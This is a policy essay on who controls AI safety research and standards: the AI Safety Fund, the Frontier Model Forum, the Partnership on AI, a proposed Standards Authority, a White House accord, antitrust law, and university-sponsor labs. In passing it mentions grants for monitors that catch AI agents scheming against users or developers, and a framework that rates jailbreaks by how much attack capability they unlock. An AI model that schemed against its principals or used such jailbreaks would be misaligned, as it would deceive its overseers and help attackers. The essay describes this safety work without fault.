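The Frontier Model Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Four philanthropic backers joined them: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (whose organisation, Schmidt Sciences, appears in later lists) and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the first commitments at over $10 million, and its annual report gives the total as $12 million. Neither splits the figure between companies and philanthropists,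 so it is unclear which group supplied most of the money.

The fund's broad subject was set at its launch. It would mainly support new evaluations of AI models and new techniques for red teaming, in which testers probe a system for harmful capabilities or outputs. AI companies could advise the fund from the start, but an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, would run it. The advisory committee would include independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) adds that Meridian would also draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies.

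Meridian approached the first grantees instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biological risks, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

For the next round, Meridian published open calls in November and December 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity invited, among other things, studies of how much AI helps people carry out cyber operations. Another AI Safety Fund *RFP* (2024) covered AI agents and ways of authenticating AI-generated media, and a separate AI Safety Fund *RFP* covered biosecurity. Applicants could suggest other topics within each field. In the cybersecurity and agent calls, projects had to study deployed versions of the most advanced models and finish within a year, with budgets of at most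 $600,000 for cybersecurity and $500,000 for agents. Meridian also stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not rule out a grant, presumably because it expected some applicants to worry about that.

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. In November the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says they were chosen from more than 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", but it doesn't identify the reviewers. Calls for proposals had closed in January, so Meridian's evaluators could have ranked the proposals before the handover, or the Forum could have made the choice itself.

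| | First round | Second round | Remaining money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the topics | The backers broadly, then Meridian | Meridian, in its calls | The Forum |
| How researchers entered | By invitation | Open calls | Not announced |
| Who chose the grantees | Meridian, with an advisory committee | Unnamed reviewers | Not announced |
| Amount | $4 million to 12 recipients | Over $5.2 million to 11 recipients | Under $2.8 million, less running costs |

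The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. Its *AI Safety Fund* page lists no third round.

### Capture or sensible focus

This history can be read as capture, in which a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the organisations it depends on. The fund began with an outside manager and now belongs to the Forum, an association that four of the fund's backers founded and help to pay for. A notice about the move, found on an unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's old website, presents the Forum's close connection to leading developers as an advantage. Because the grants are limited to deployed models, grantees cannot use them to study systems that companies are still training or use only internally. The fund's stated aim has also narrowed from expanding a field of research to clearing bottlenecks,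 and the companies' association will decide what counts as a bottleneck.

The fund had to move because Meridian closed, and nothing published suggests that the companies pushed Meridian out. At the second round's average of about $470,000 a grant, the remaining money would pay for five or six projects, too few to expand a field. People who work with developers every day may know better than anyone else which tests are missing. The rule about deployed models is also practical, since outside researchers usually can't access models that haven't been deployed.

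The grants only partly support the idea that its backers have captured the fund. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users or developers, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Either project could produce results that embarrass the backers. But none of the 11 project titles mentions AI-generated media, although Meridian had asked for proposals on it and the Forum's annual report lists synthetic content among the risks the round addresses. Perhaps the proposals on that topic were weak. SecureBio and another winner, Nemesys Insights, had already built biological benchmarks with the fund's money, so renewals mattered here too.

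None of this shows what the Forum does with full control, because Meridian ran the first round and wrote the calls for the second. The remaining grants will be more informative, particularly if the Forum publishes who reviewed the proposals and which ones they rejected.

The Forum has given up some control elsewhere. With Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, it is funding a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices with a biological procedure. The NAAIMES testing guide left out this kind of study. *Latest from the FMF* says that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results first, and that this review will determine whether and when they are published. The arrangement protects against dangerous disclosures and stops the Forum from quietly withholding a bad result on its own, though the board could still withhold one on security grounds.

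Public funders steer research too. AISI, the British institute, asked in its *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) for research that would complement its own work. Funders usually prefer some topics to others, so steering alone does not show capture. The test for capture is whether a funder steers research away from questions whose answers would hurt it.

### What sponsors' topics have in common

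Research on other industries suggests that funding often steers what gets studied. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how corporate sponsorship affects research agendas. According to the University of Sydney's (2018) summary of the review, 19 of the studies showed that industry tended to favour questions about products and activities that companies could sell. Another seven drew on internal company documents, which described strategies for moving whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The remaining ten were surveys and interviews with researchers.

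*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an earlier study by Fabbri and colleagues of research funding in the food industry. Of the projects that food companies sponsored, 40% looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, and only 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if each project was honest and well designed, readers of the whole set would learn far more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

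Internal documents are the strongest evidence of what companies intended. US court cases made more than 70 million pages of tobacco industry documents public, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of researchers who took alcohol industry money early in their careers. Nothing on that scale is public about AI safety funding. The wider evidence is mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites work that found no significant skew in university agendas from commercial ties.

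Social media research is closer to AI, partly because some of the same companies pay for it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of their 295 articles had at least one author with a recent tie to a social media company. They sorted the articles into five groups by the literature they cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of it experiments with false headlines, and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms. They were neither unusually common nor scarce in the other three groups, which included mental health.

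The 49% figure could overstate or understate ties to companies. It counts an article if even one author had collaborated with a company's employees in the previous three to five years, which is a weak tie. But public records also miss a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they could find only 14% of the listed years of company funding in public sources.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for AI itself in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in real use, such as medical settings, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. Only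 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

Strauss and colleagues found that companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did (16% against 12%, after adjusting for each institution's share of the authors). Company work concentrated on aligning models (making them behave as intended) and testing them, mostly before release. Universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies overall, but the gap varied by risk. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, but 28 to the companies' 24 on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors. This pattern makes commercial sense, since customers complain about wrong answers.

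The gap between 4% and 6% is small compared with how much both groups neglect the subject. University researchers have no product to protect, but they may lack the data to study AI in use, since companies hold the logs. The keyword search could miss relevant papers, and the counts leave out any research that companies did not publish. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped fund both this study and the AI Safety Fund, so one of the fund's backers has also paid for criticism of the companies' agenda.

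The AI Safety Fund's rule about deployed models does little to fill this gap. Researchers can test a released model for dangerous knowledge, but to learn how millions of people use it, they would need somebody to share the usage logs.

### Influence and selection

A tilt in sponsored research can arise without money changing anybody's mind, because funders also choose people who already agree with them. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. That philosophy may also lead researchers who hold it to join an AI company or apply to its safety fund. In the interviews in Fabbri's review, researchers disagreed about how far industry should shape agendas, and their views tended to match whether they had accepted industry money, according to Research Career's *Research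 risked by corporate distortion*. This could be because the money changed their views or because their existing views affected whether they took it.

A funder can shift what a field studies by choosing whom to fund, even if no researcher changes topic. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, half of them on catastrophic misuse and half on everyday harms. A funder gives grants to 40 of the misuse researchers, which lets each of them write two papers a year. The field now produces 90 papers on misuse and 50 on everyday harms, so misuse rises from 50% of papers to 64%. Interviewing all 100 researchers about interference would not reveal this shift, because none of them was pressured to change topic.

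The attention that sponsored work gets can add to the effect. In the social media sample, articles with company ties had roughly twice the impact of independent ones, measured by citations, news stories and policy documents. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage in AI. This may be because companies fund better researchers or supply better data, but new students will still see more of the sponsored work when they choose a subject.

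A shared body needs different fixes for influence and selection. Guaranteeing that grantees can publish whatever they find protects them from influence, but it doesn't affect selection, which happens before the grant starts.

The AI Safety Fund's second round could help separate the two, because it had more than 100 proposals and only 11 winners. Comparing the topics of all the proposals with those of the winners would show what the reviewers selected for. If the reviewers scored the proposals, somebody could also check whether the subjects studied by narrow winners and narrow losers diverged over the next few years. Neither comparison would include studies that researchers never proposed because they didn't fit any call for proposals.

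## Who gets a seat, who gets a vote and who can block from outside

An organisation can influence a shared body by funding it, sitting on its board, taking part in discussions without a vote, or staying outside and persuading a government not to help. These roles give it very different amounts of power to stop a project.

### The Frontier Model Forum's board

Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The members fund and oversee it. Its annual report for fiscal 2024 and 2025 lists six board members, one from each company.

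| Company | Board member's job |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

At least four of these jobs are in policy or public affairs, and none has "research" in its title. People in such jobs are probably quick to see how a regulator or journalist would read a draft, which may make them cautious about what the Forum publishes. But they don't have to do the technical work, because the companies' specialists contribute to it and the biology workstream also brings in outside experts.

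The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, and says that it does not lobby. Neither its governance page nor its annual report gives a voting rule. With six board members, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority would both require four votes, so three companies could block a proposal under either rule. A three-quarters majority would require five votes, so two companies could block. One company could block a proposal alone only if the board required unanimity or consensus.

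Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, hold half of the Forum's seats. Under a simple-majority or two-thirds rule, the three could block any proposal by voting together, but they would need the vote of Amazon, Meta or Microsoft to pass one. Needing another company's vote may be one reason to start a new body, although press reports point instead to the failure of a federal plan.

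Membership fees probably give the companies less power over the Forum than their staff and information do. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. If all six companies paid equally in 2025, each paid $500,000, and the other five could easily have covered the loss of one fee. Between 55% and 61% of spending went to programmes, which is less than $2 million a year if the Forum spent no more than it earned. That is enough for meetings and reports but not for large-scale testing of the most advanced models. For more ambitious work, the Forum depends on members to lend specialists, give access to their models and disclose what has gone wrong. A company that withholds this help can stall a project under any voting rule.

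### Who may join the Forum

To join the Forum, a firm must meet three criteria. It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) or deploy them at scale. It must have a track record of safety, which it can demonstrate through documentation, reviews, research and evaluation. It must also clearly intend to contribute to the Forum's work.

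A company can meet the first criterion without matching the latest models, because the Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Companies can show this with ordinary benchmarks or with tests of high-risk capabilities. A model released in December 2026 has to beat those already in wide use in December 2025, but it can be worse than everything released since. A company six months behind the leaders would normally qualify, but one two years behind would not.

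The safety criterion leaves more to judgement. No benchmark measures a track record of safety, and the published criteria don't specify who assesses an applicant's record or how many existing members must approve it. A member that wanted to keep out a competitor could object that the competitor's record was insufficient, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the objection was sincere.

Screening applicants also involves a trade-off. In the earlier example of five companies setting a testing standard, a newcomer satisfied with the existing level of 2 would have vetoed every increase under unanimity. Keeping such a company out makes it easier for the others to agree on a demanding standard, but it leaves the developers who care least about safety with no obligations under the agreement.

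### What the members produce together

Some of the Forum's publications describe what companies already do, such as a July 2024 brief on how they protect frontier systems from attack. Others are meant to settle what companies should do. A March 2025 brief proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts and those to keep private. A May 2025 brief described an "emerging industry consensus" on a biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's abilities in biology may require further assessment or stronger safeguards.

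The members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round the safeguards, and corrupted training data.
- **Threats** include people trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

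Exchanging warnings under the agreement could stop an attacker who tries the same trick once on each of several developers. However, the annual report does not include the number of warnings exchanged, so it is hard to judge how much members use the agreement. The Forum's mandate is to help information flow between government, academia, civil society and industry, but only the member firms signed the agreement. Other developers benefit only if somebody passes the warnings on.

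In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that produces excellent attack code but takes an expert weeks to find might rank below a slightly weaker one that anybody can copy into a chat window. Without a shared scale, two companies could rate the same jailbreak differently, and either could fix minor problems before serious ones.

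The Forum will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them "in consultation with our members" before updating the framework. Outsiders can therefore suggest changes but cannot require them. The ratings should help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first, though the announcement sets no deadline for fixing them.

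The announcement quotes supporters at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but nobody at Meta. Meta may have objected to the framework, left the Forum or just not sent a quotation.

### A seat without a veto

The Partnership on AI's 2025 report thanks about 140 partners, including Apple, campaign groups such as Article 19, universities, news organisations and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. When Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the organisation in 2016, they promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate board members. But most partners have no director of their own, so they depend on persuading others.

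Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020 after about a year as a partner. In its resignation letter, it acknowledged that it had learned from other partners but complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" to play. It also said it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically.

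The letter also described a disagreement about what the Partnership should recommend. Access Now wanted red lines around some uses of AI, including a complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It rejected approaches based on ethics or on managing risk. Because the partners held "radically differing views", Access Now found their joint publications of little use for its own priorities. More governments were becoming willing to ban facial recognition, so it chose to focus on that issue.

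Access Now was in the same position as the company in the earlier example that wants a standard of 9. A joint text that asked for much less offered it little, and staying would have taken staff time and could have lent credibility to recommendations it opposed. Its departure had a drawback for everyone else, because the remaining partners could agree more easily without having moved any closer to Access Now's position.

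The letter is one former partner's account, and it can't show how companies would have behaved without the Partnership. An organisation that wants a ban is likely to be disappointed by any forum where it must persuade the companies that sell the technology. The letter's complaint about consultation is harder to dismiss, since companies could have consulted civil society without accepting a ban.

The 2025 report lists the American Civil Liberties Union, Article 19 and the video-based human rights group WITNESS as partners, but not Access Now. Some of the Partnership's recent work relates to Access Now's complaints. Eighteen organisations that support the Partnership's framework on AI-generated media submitted case studies, and Google contributed to the final round. Outsiders can check these case studies, but the studies can't establish that the framework caused a company to act differently.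 The Partnership also published guidance on working with people affected by AI systems. None of the 2025 publications in the report proposes a ban in its title.

A 2025 proposal would give stakeholder groups formal veto rights over high-risk decisions. The effect of a veto would depend on which decisions it covered. A veto over a company's deployment of a surveillance system would stop the deployment, while a veto over the Partnership's guidance on surveillance would stop only the guidance, and companies could continue to sell the technology. Access Now could have used a veto over guidance to keep weak recommendations from appearing in the Partnership's name, but not to obtain the ban it wanted.

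### How the federal plan for a standards body failed

Opponents without a seat or vote changed the Standards Authority for Frontier AI before it existed. Three days after Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body on 14 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies that make the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled by August.

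Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was also publicly sceptical of new AI regulation. In September, The Straits Times quoted him as saying that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science".

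These two men's opposition may have caused the lack of support inside the administration that Stan describes, or only reinforced it. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and might have refused to sign the order even if they had not opposed it.

Still, opponents had the easier task. An executive order needs the president's signature, so he can block one by not signing it. Supporters had to persuade Trump to act and settle the details of a new organisation. Zuckerberg and Huang only had to encourage him to do nothing, without needing to join the talks or offer an alternative.

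李 reports that, after the order stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any further. This may have given opponents a second chance to block federal action. If "the industry" includes Meta and Nvidia, either company can delay the government by continuing to disagree.

The opposition had helped to remove the plan's legal backing, but the three developers could still work together and make rules for themselves without anyone else's permission. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they were already in talks when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. By 24 September they were planning to start without government oversight.

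### What the Standards Authority would do

According to 李, the Authority would specify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made, in addition to its planned work on testing, incident reports and auditors. This could matter a great deal, because two companies can both promise to "test for dangerous capabilities" and mean quite different things.

By September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, already does some testing, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources for increasingly complex evaluations. A private body that tested the same models could add capacity, but it could also let developers choose the more lenient examiner.

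The companies seem to want support from both political parties, since the people under consideration to lead the Authority include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list, so the list does not show who will run the body.

Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. But the Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. If these developers' models became capable enough, the developers could later be subject to rules that the Authority had written without them.

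This is a particular concern for developers of open models, which anybody can download, run and modify. Suppose a standard requires a developer to monitor how people use its model and to shut the model off after a serious incident. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply, but the standard would exclude open models, even without mentioning them, because their developers have no control over downloaded copies.

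Such a rule may make sense for safety, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the model once it is released. It would also protect the three founding companies from cheaper competition. Outsiders could learn something about the Authority's motives by seeing whether it accepts other evidence of safety, such as tests showing that a model stays harmless after determined attempts to modify it.

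The cost of certification could exclude smaller companies even if the rules were neutral. If certifying a model cost $2 million, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue, while a company with $20 million would spend 10%.

In 李's account, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by creating new institutions, which may not solve the problem. The Forum already exists to identify good practice and support standards, and the same three companies sit on its board. A new body could mainly add enforcement, but its founders had not said how that would work.

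### The opponents sign an accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after news of the private plan, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a safety agreement alongside the three companies behind that plan. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process.

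The accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of its measures were already in place at the six companies. This may be why companies that disagreed about regulation could all sign it. The requirement for outside auditors and independent board committees could still change practice at companies that had neither.

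The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This gave Meta and Nvidia a seat in discussions that may overlap with the Standards Authority's work. If those meetings need everyone's agreement, either company can block a proposal there without going through the president. But anything they accept will cover more of the industry than a standard that only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI adopt.

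| Company | On the Frontier Model Forum's board | Partner of the Partnership on AI | Planning the Standards Authority | Signed the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes |
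| xAI | No | No | No | Yes |

The first two columns come from the organisations' latest annual reports, and membership may have changed since. Only Google and OpenAI appear in all four columns. A company that loses an argument in one body can often raise it again in another, and one that dislikes all the available standards can cite its membership of the least demanding body as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

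Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text allows for both readings because it leaves open whether its measures could later become law. Companies therefore have reason to care about the wording of voluntary standards, since lawmakers may eventually copy them.

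### What FINRA has that the AI plans lack

The companies modelled the Standards Authority on FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, but in September the AI plan lacked the features that give FINRA its independence and power.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Nobody at first, then possibly every developer that deploys a frontier model in the US | Undecided | Nobody |
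| Government oversight | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes | None | None |
| Who governs | A board on which public governors outnumber industry's | A mostly independent board | Undecided | Each company's own board |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Possible loss of access to the US market | Undecided | None |

A threat to leave carries less weight when membership is compulsory. A broker who quits FINRA generally can't keep selling securities to the public, so FINRA can impose a rule that a large broker dislikes. Google, Anthropic or OpenAI could leave a voluntary Standards Authority and still release models, and losing any one of them would badly damage a body with three founders. Each could therefore effectively veto serious decisions, however independent the board was.

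Public control of FINRA's board is also less secure than its public majority suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a worry about "composition drift", in which public representatives acquire conflicts of interest that pull the board away from public priorities. On a hypothetical board with nine public and eight industry governors, one public governor who hopes for a job in the industry could change the outcome of a vote.

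The Council compares evaluators paid by the AI companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned fees from the companies whose debt they rated. It recommends that no AI company's money pay for defining "safe" and "tested", though companies could fund shared testing tools.

Evaluators also need access to models. FINRA's inspectors can demand access by right, but AI developers currently grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Unless the Standards Authority's members bind themselves in advance, a company that expects a bad result could delay access or restrict the tests. An independent board could object, but it would have no results to publish.

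The government could also gain a veto over what the Authority discloses. Tests of a frontier model might reveal a new way to carry out a cyberattack, whereas FINRA's examinations, as the Council points out, don't produce national security secrets. If officials classified such a finding, the Authority might be unable to share it with the public or even with other developers. Classifying too little would also be dangerous, because the Authority would hold valuable information about every major developer's unreleased models and would attract spies.

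*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. Such a regulator could change its priorities whenever the president did. FINRA's supervisor, the SEC, has traditionally operated at some distance from the White House, so an AI body that copied FINRA's industry funding and public majority but answered directly to the president would be quite different from FINRA.

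### Antitrust law as an outside constraint

Even if every member agrees, customers and competitors can challenge joint work in court. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They usually judge joint standards more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, so a lawsuit can worry companies even when they expect to win.

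A standards body's voting procedures can create legal risk. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (US Supreme Court, 1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members, whose votes helped defeat a proposal to approve plastic conduit by 394 to 390. The steel producers had followed the association's rules, but the Court held that this did not make them immune from antitrust liability. An AI standards body that let established developers outvote open-model companies could face a similar challenge, particularly if the technical reasons for its decision looked weak.

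On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

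The subscribers must show that there was an agreement, because companies may independently reach the same opinion and say so in public. An agreement would be easier to show if several companies had signed a standard. The argument would then be about how the standard affected competition.

Some safety agreements carry much more antitrust risk than others. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak hardly restricts what either company can sell, and a common testing method restricts it a little more. If companies promise not to release any model that fails the test, customers may have to wait for new products. A promise to slow all development gives customers less of what they are paying for and most resembles a cartel's limits on output, even if the companies sincerely want to prevent a disaster. A cautious lawyer will therefore steer a shared body towards measurement and information-sharing, and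 away from joint decisions to hold back a dangerous model.

Federal oversight might have reduced this antitrust risk. US courts have held that antitrust law does not apply in parts of the securities industry where it would conflict with the SEC's close supervision. A private Standards Authority could not make that argument, and the president's support for the accord does not by itself exempt the companies' meetings from antitrust law. By helping to defeat the federal plan, Meta and Nvidia may have left its private replacement more exposed to lawsuits.

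Congress could pass an exemption, but most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed one. They favoured guidance from regulators instead, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Guidance would tell companies which agreements the government was unlikely to challenge, but subscribers or competitors could still sue.

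## How sponsors and universities share control of joint research

Companies, governments and charities often pay universities to do research that the sponsors could not or would not do themselves. Such a project goes through a call for proposals, selection, a contract, the research itself, publication and perhaps a second grant. Somebody can stop or change it at each stage.

Two programmes publish enough of their rules for outsiders to follow a project through most of its stages. The Alignment Project, which AISI leads, funds research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, of which OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million, or about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join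 UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That announcement gives no figure for any other backer, though the UK government had earlier said Amazon was offering up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

The other programme is a joint AI laboratory that MIT and IBM set up in 2017, with $240 million from IBM over ten years. According to MIT (2021), seven more companies had joined by 2021 and added $30 million, so IBM was still paying nearly nine tenths of the total. Most of the lab's research is about AI in general rather than safety, but it is a clear example of a university and a sponsor choosing projects together.

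### Writing the call

Whoever writes the call for proposals can exclude a research question before any reviewer sees it. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges for the Alignment Project: stopping AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt to, and designing systems that don't attempt such actions. A study of how AI affects wages would address neither challenge.

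Expert advisers guide the Project's research focus. One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes. OpenAI joined too late to influence the call as a sponsor, announcing its funding five months after applications closed. Nothing published suggests that Kolter steered the call in OpenAI's favour.

Both partners in the MIT-IBM lab set its scope, which has changed. The 2017 agreement listed four research areas, and the fourth was how AI will affect society, according to CIOL's *IBM and MIT team up for a new joint AI lab*. In April 2026 the partners relaunched the lab with three areas: AI, algorithms and quantum computing. MIT says each area has one leader from MIT and one from IBM. A professor could still propose a study of AI's social effects under AI, but the subject no longer has its own area. The partners announced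 the new scope jointly, so outsiders can't tell which of them wanted the change, or whether they simply needed room for quantum computing.

Faculty write the proposals for MIT's Generative AI Impact Consortium, but its founding companies, which numbered seven once InterSystems (2025) joined, can still affect which questions seem worth proposing. One of the consortium's directors told MIT that "our timelines align with industry needs". This suits companies that want results soon, but a researcher with a ten-year question might reasonably decide not to apply.

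Some universities sell a say in the research agenda more openly. At the UCSC GenAI Center, part of the University of California, Santa Cruz, every member company gets a seat on an industry board. Some membership levels also let a company propose research projects, according to the center's *Affiliates*. One tier at MIT's computer science laboratory offers companies a "seat at the table" to inform research projects (MIT CSAIL, 2025). A seat on an advisory board doesn't give a company a veto, but the company can let its membership lapse if the faculty ignore it.

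### Choosing the projects

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About 700 proposals failed at the first stage and 41 at the second, so those who drew up the shortlist had far more influence over what the Project would study than those who made the final choice.

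| | Alignment Project | MIT-IBM lab |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main review | AISI researchers read short expressions of interest and draw up a shortlist | An MIT researcher and an IBM researcher must agree to apply together |
| Main review | An expert panel | Experts from both MIT and IBM |
| Final decision | A selection board | Two chairs, one from each side |

The first-stage reviewers were AISI researchers, whom the Project calls Research Sponsors. They were due to judge the expressions of interest, which included problem statements of at most 500 words, within a week of the deadline. Proposals had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and come from a capable team. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). If the reviewers had rejected every proposal on some awkward subject, the applicants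 could not easily have found out.

A Research Sponsor then spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its proposal, including its scope, methods and budget. AISI kept these sponsors off the final panel so that nobody would judge a proposal they had helped to write. This is a sensible precaution against favouritism, but a sponsor can still change the project, because an applicant who has beaten seven others to reach the shortlist is unlikely to reject a suggestion from the funder's own expert. Many of the suggestions were probably good.

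Advisers' own organisations can also win money. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, received one of the 60 grants while Bengio was on the Project's advisory board. AISI must consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, and under its rules advisers have no part in choosing grantees. But advisers guide the research focus, so a proposal from an adviser's organisation has a good chance of fitting it.

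The backers have a more direct way to influence which projects are selected. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder review and score full applications by its own criteria, but doesn't explain how much those scores count. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's funding does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that the Project can support. The dates are consistent with this account, but it tells us less about the companies that joined at the start, such as Anthropic and Amazon, which could have scored applications.

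The MIT-IBM lab gives its sponsor a larger formal role. In its first four years, the lab received more than 330 proposals and made 125 grants. As MIT described the process in 2021, experts from both sides reviewed each proposal, a steering committee with equal numbers from MIT and IBM discussed them, and the two chairs, an MIT dean and an IBM vice president, made the final awards. MIT's description includes no way to break a tie. If both chairs had to agree, either could veto a project's funding.

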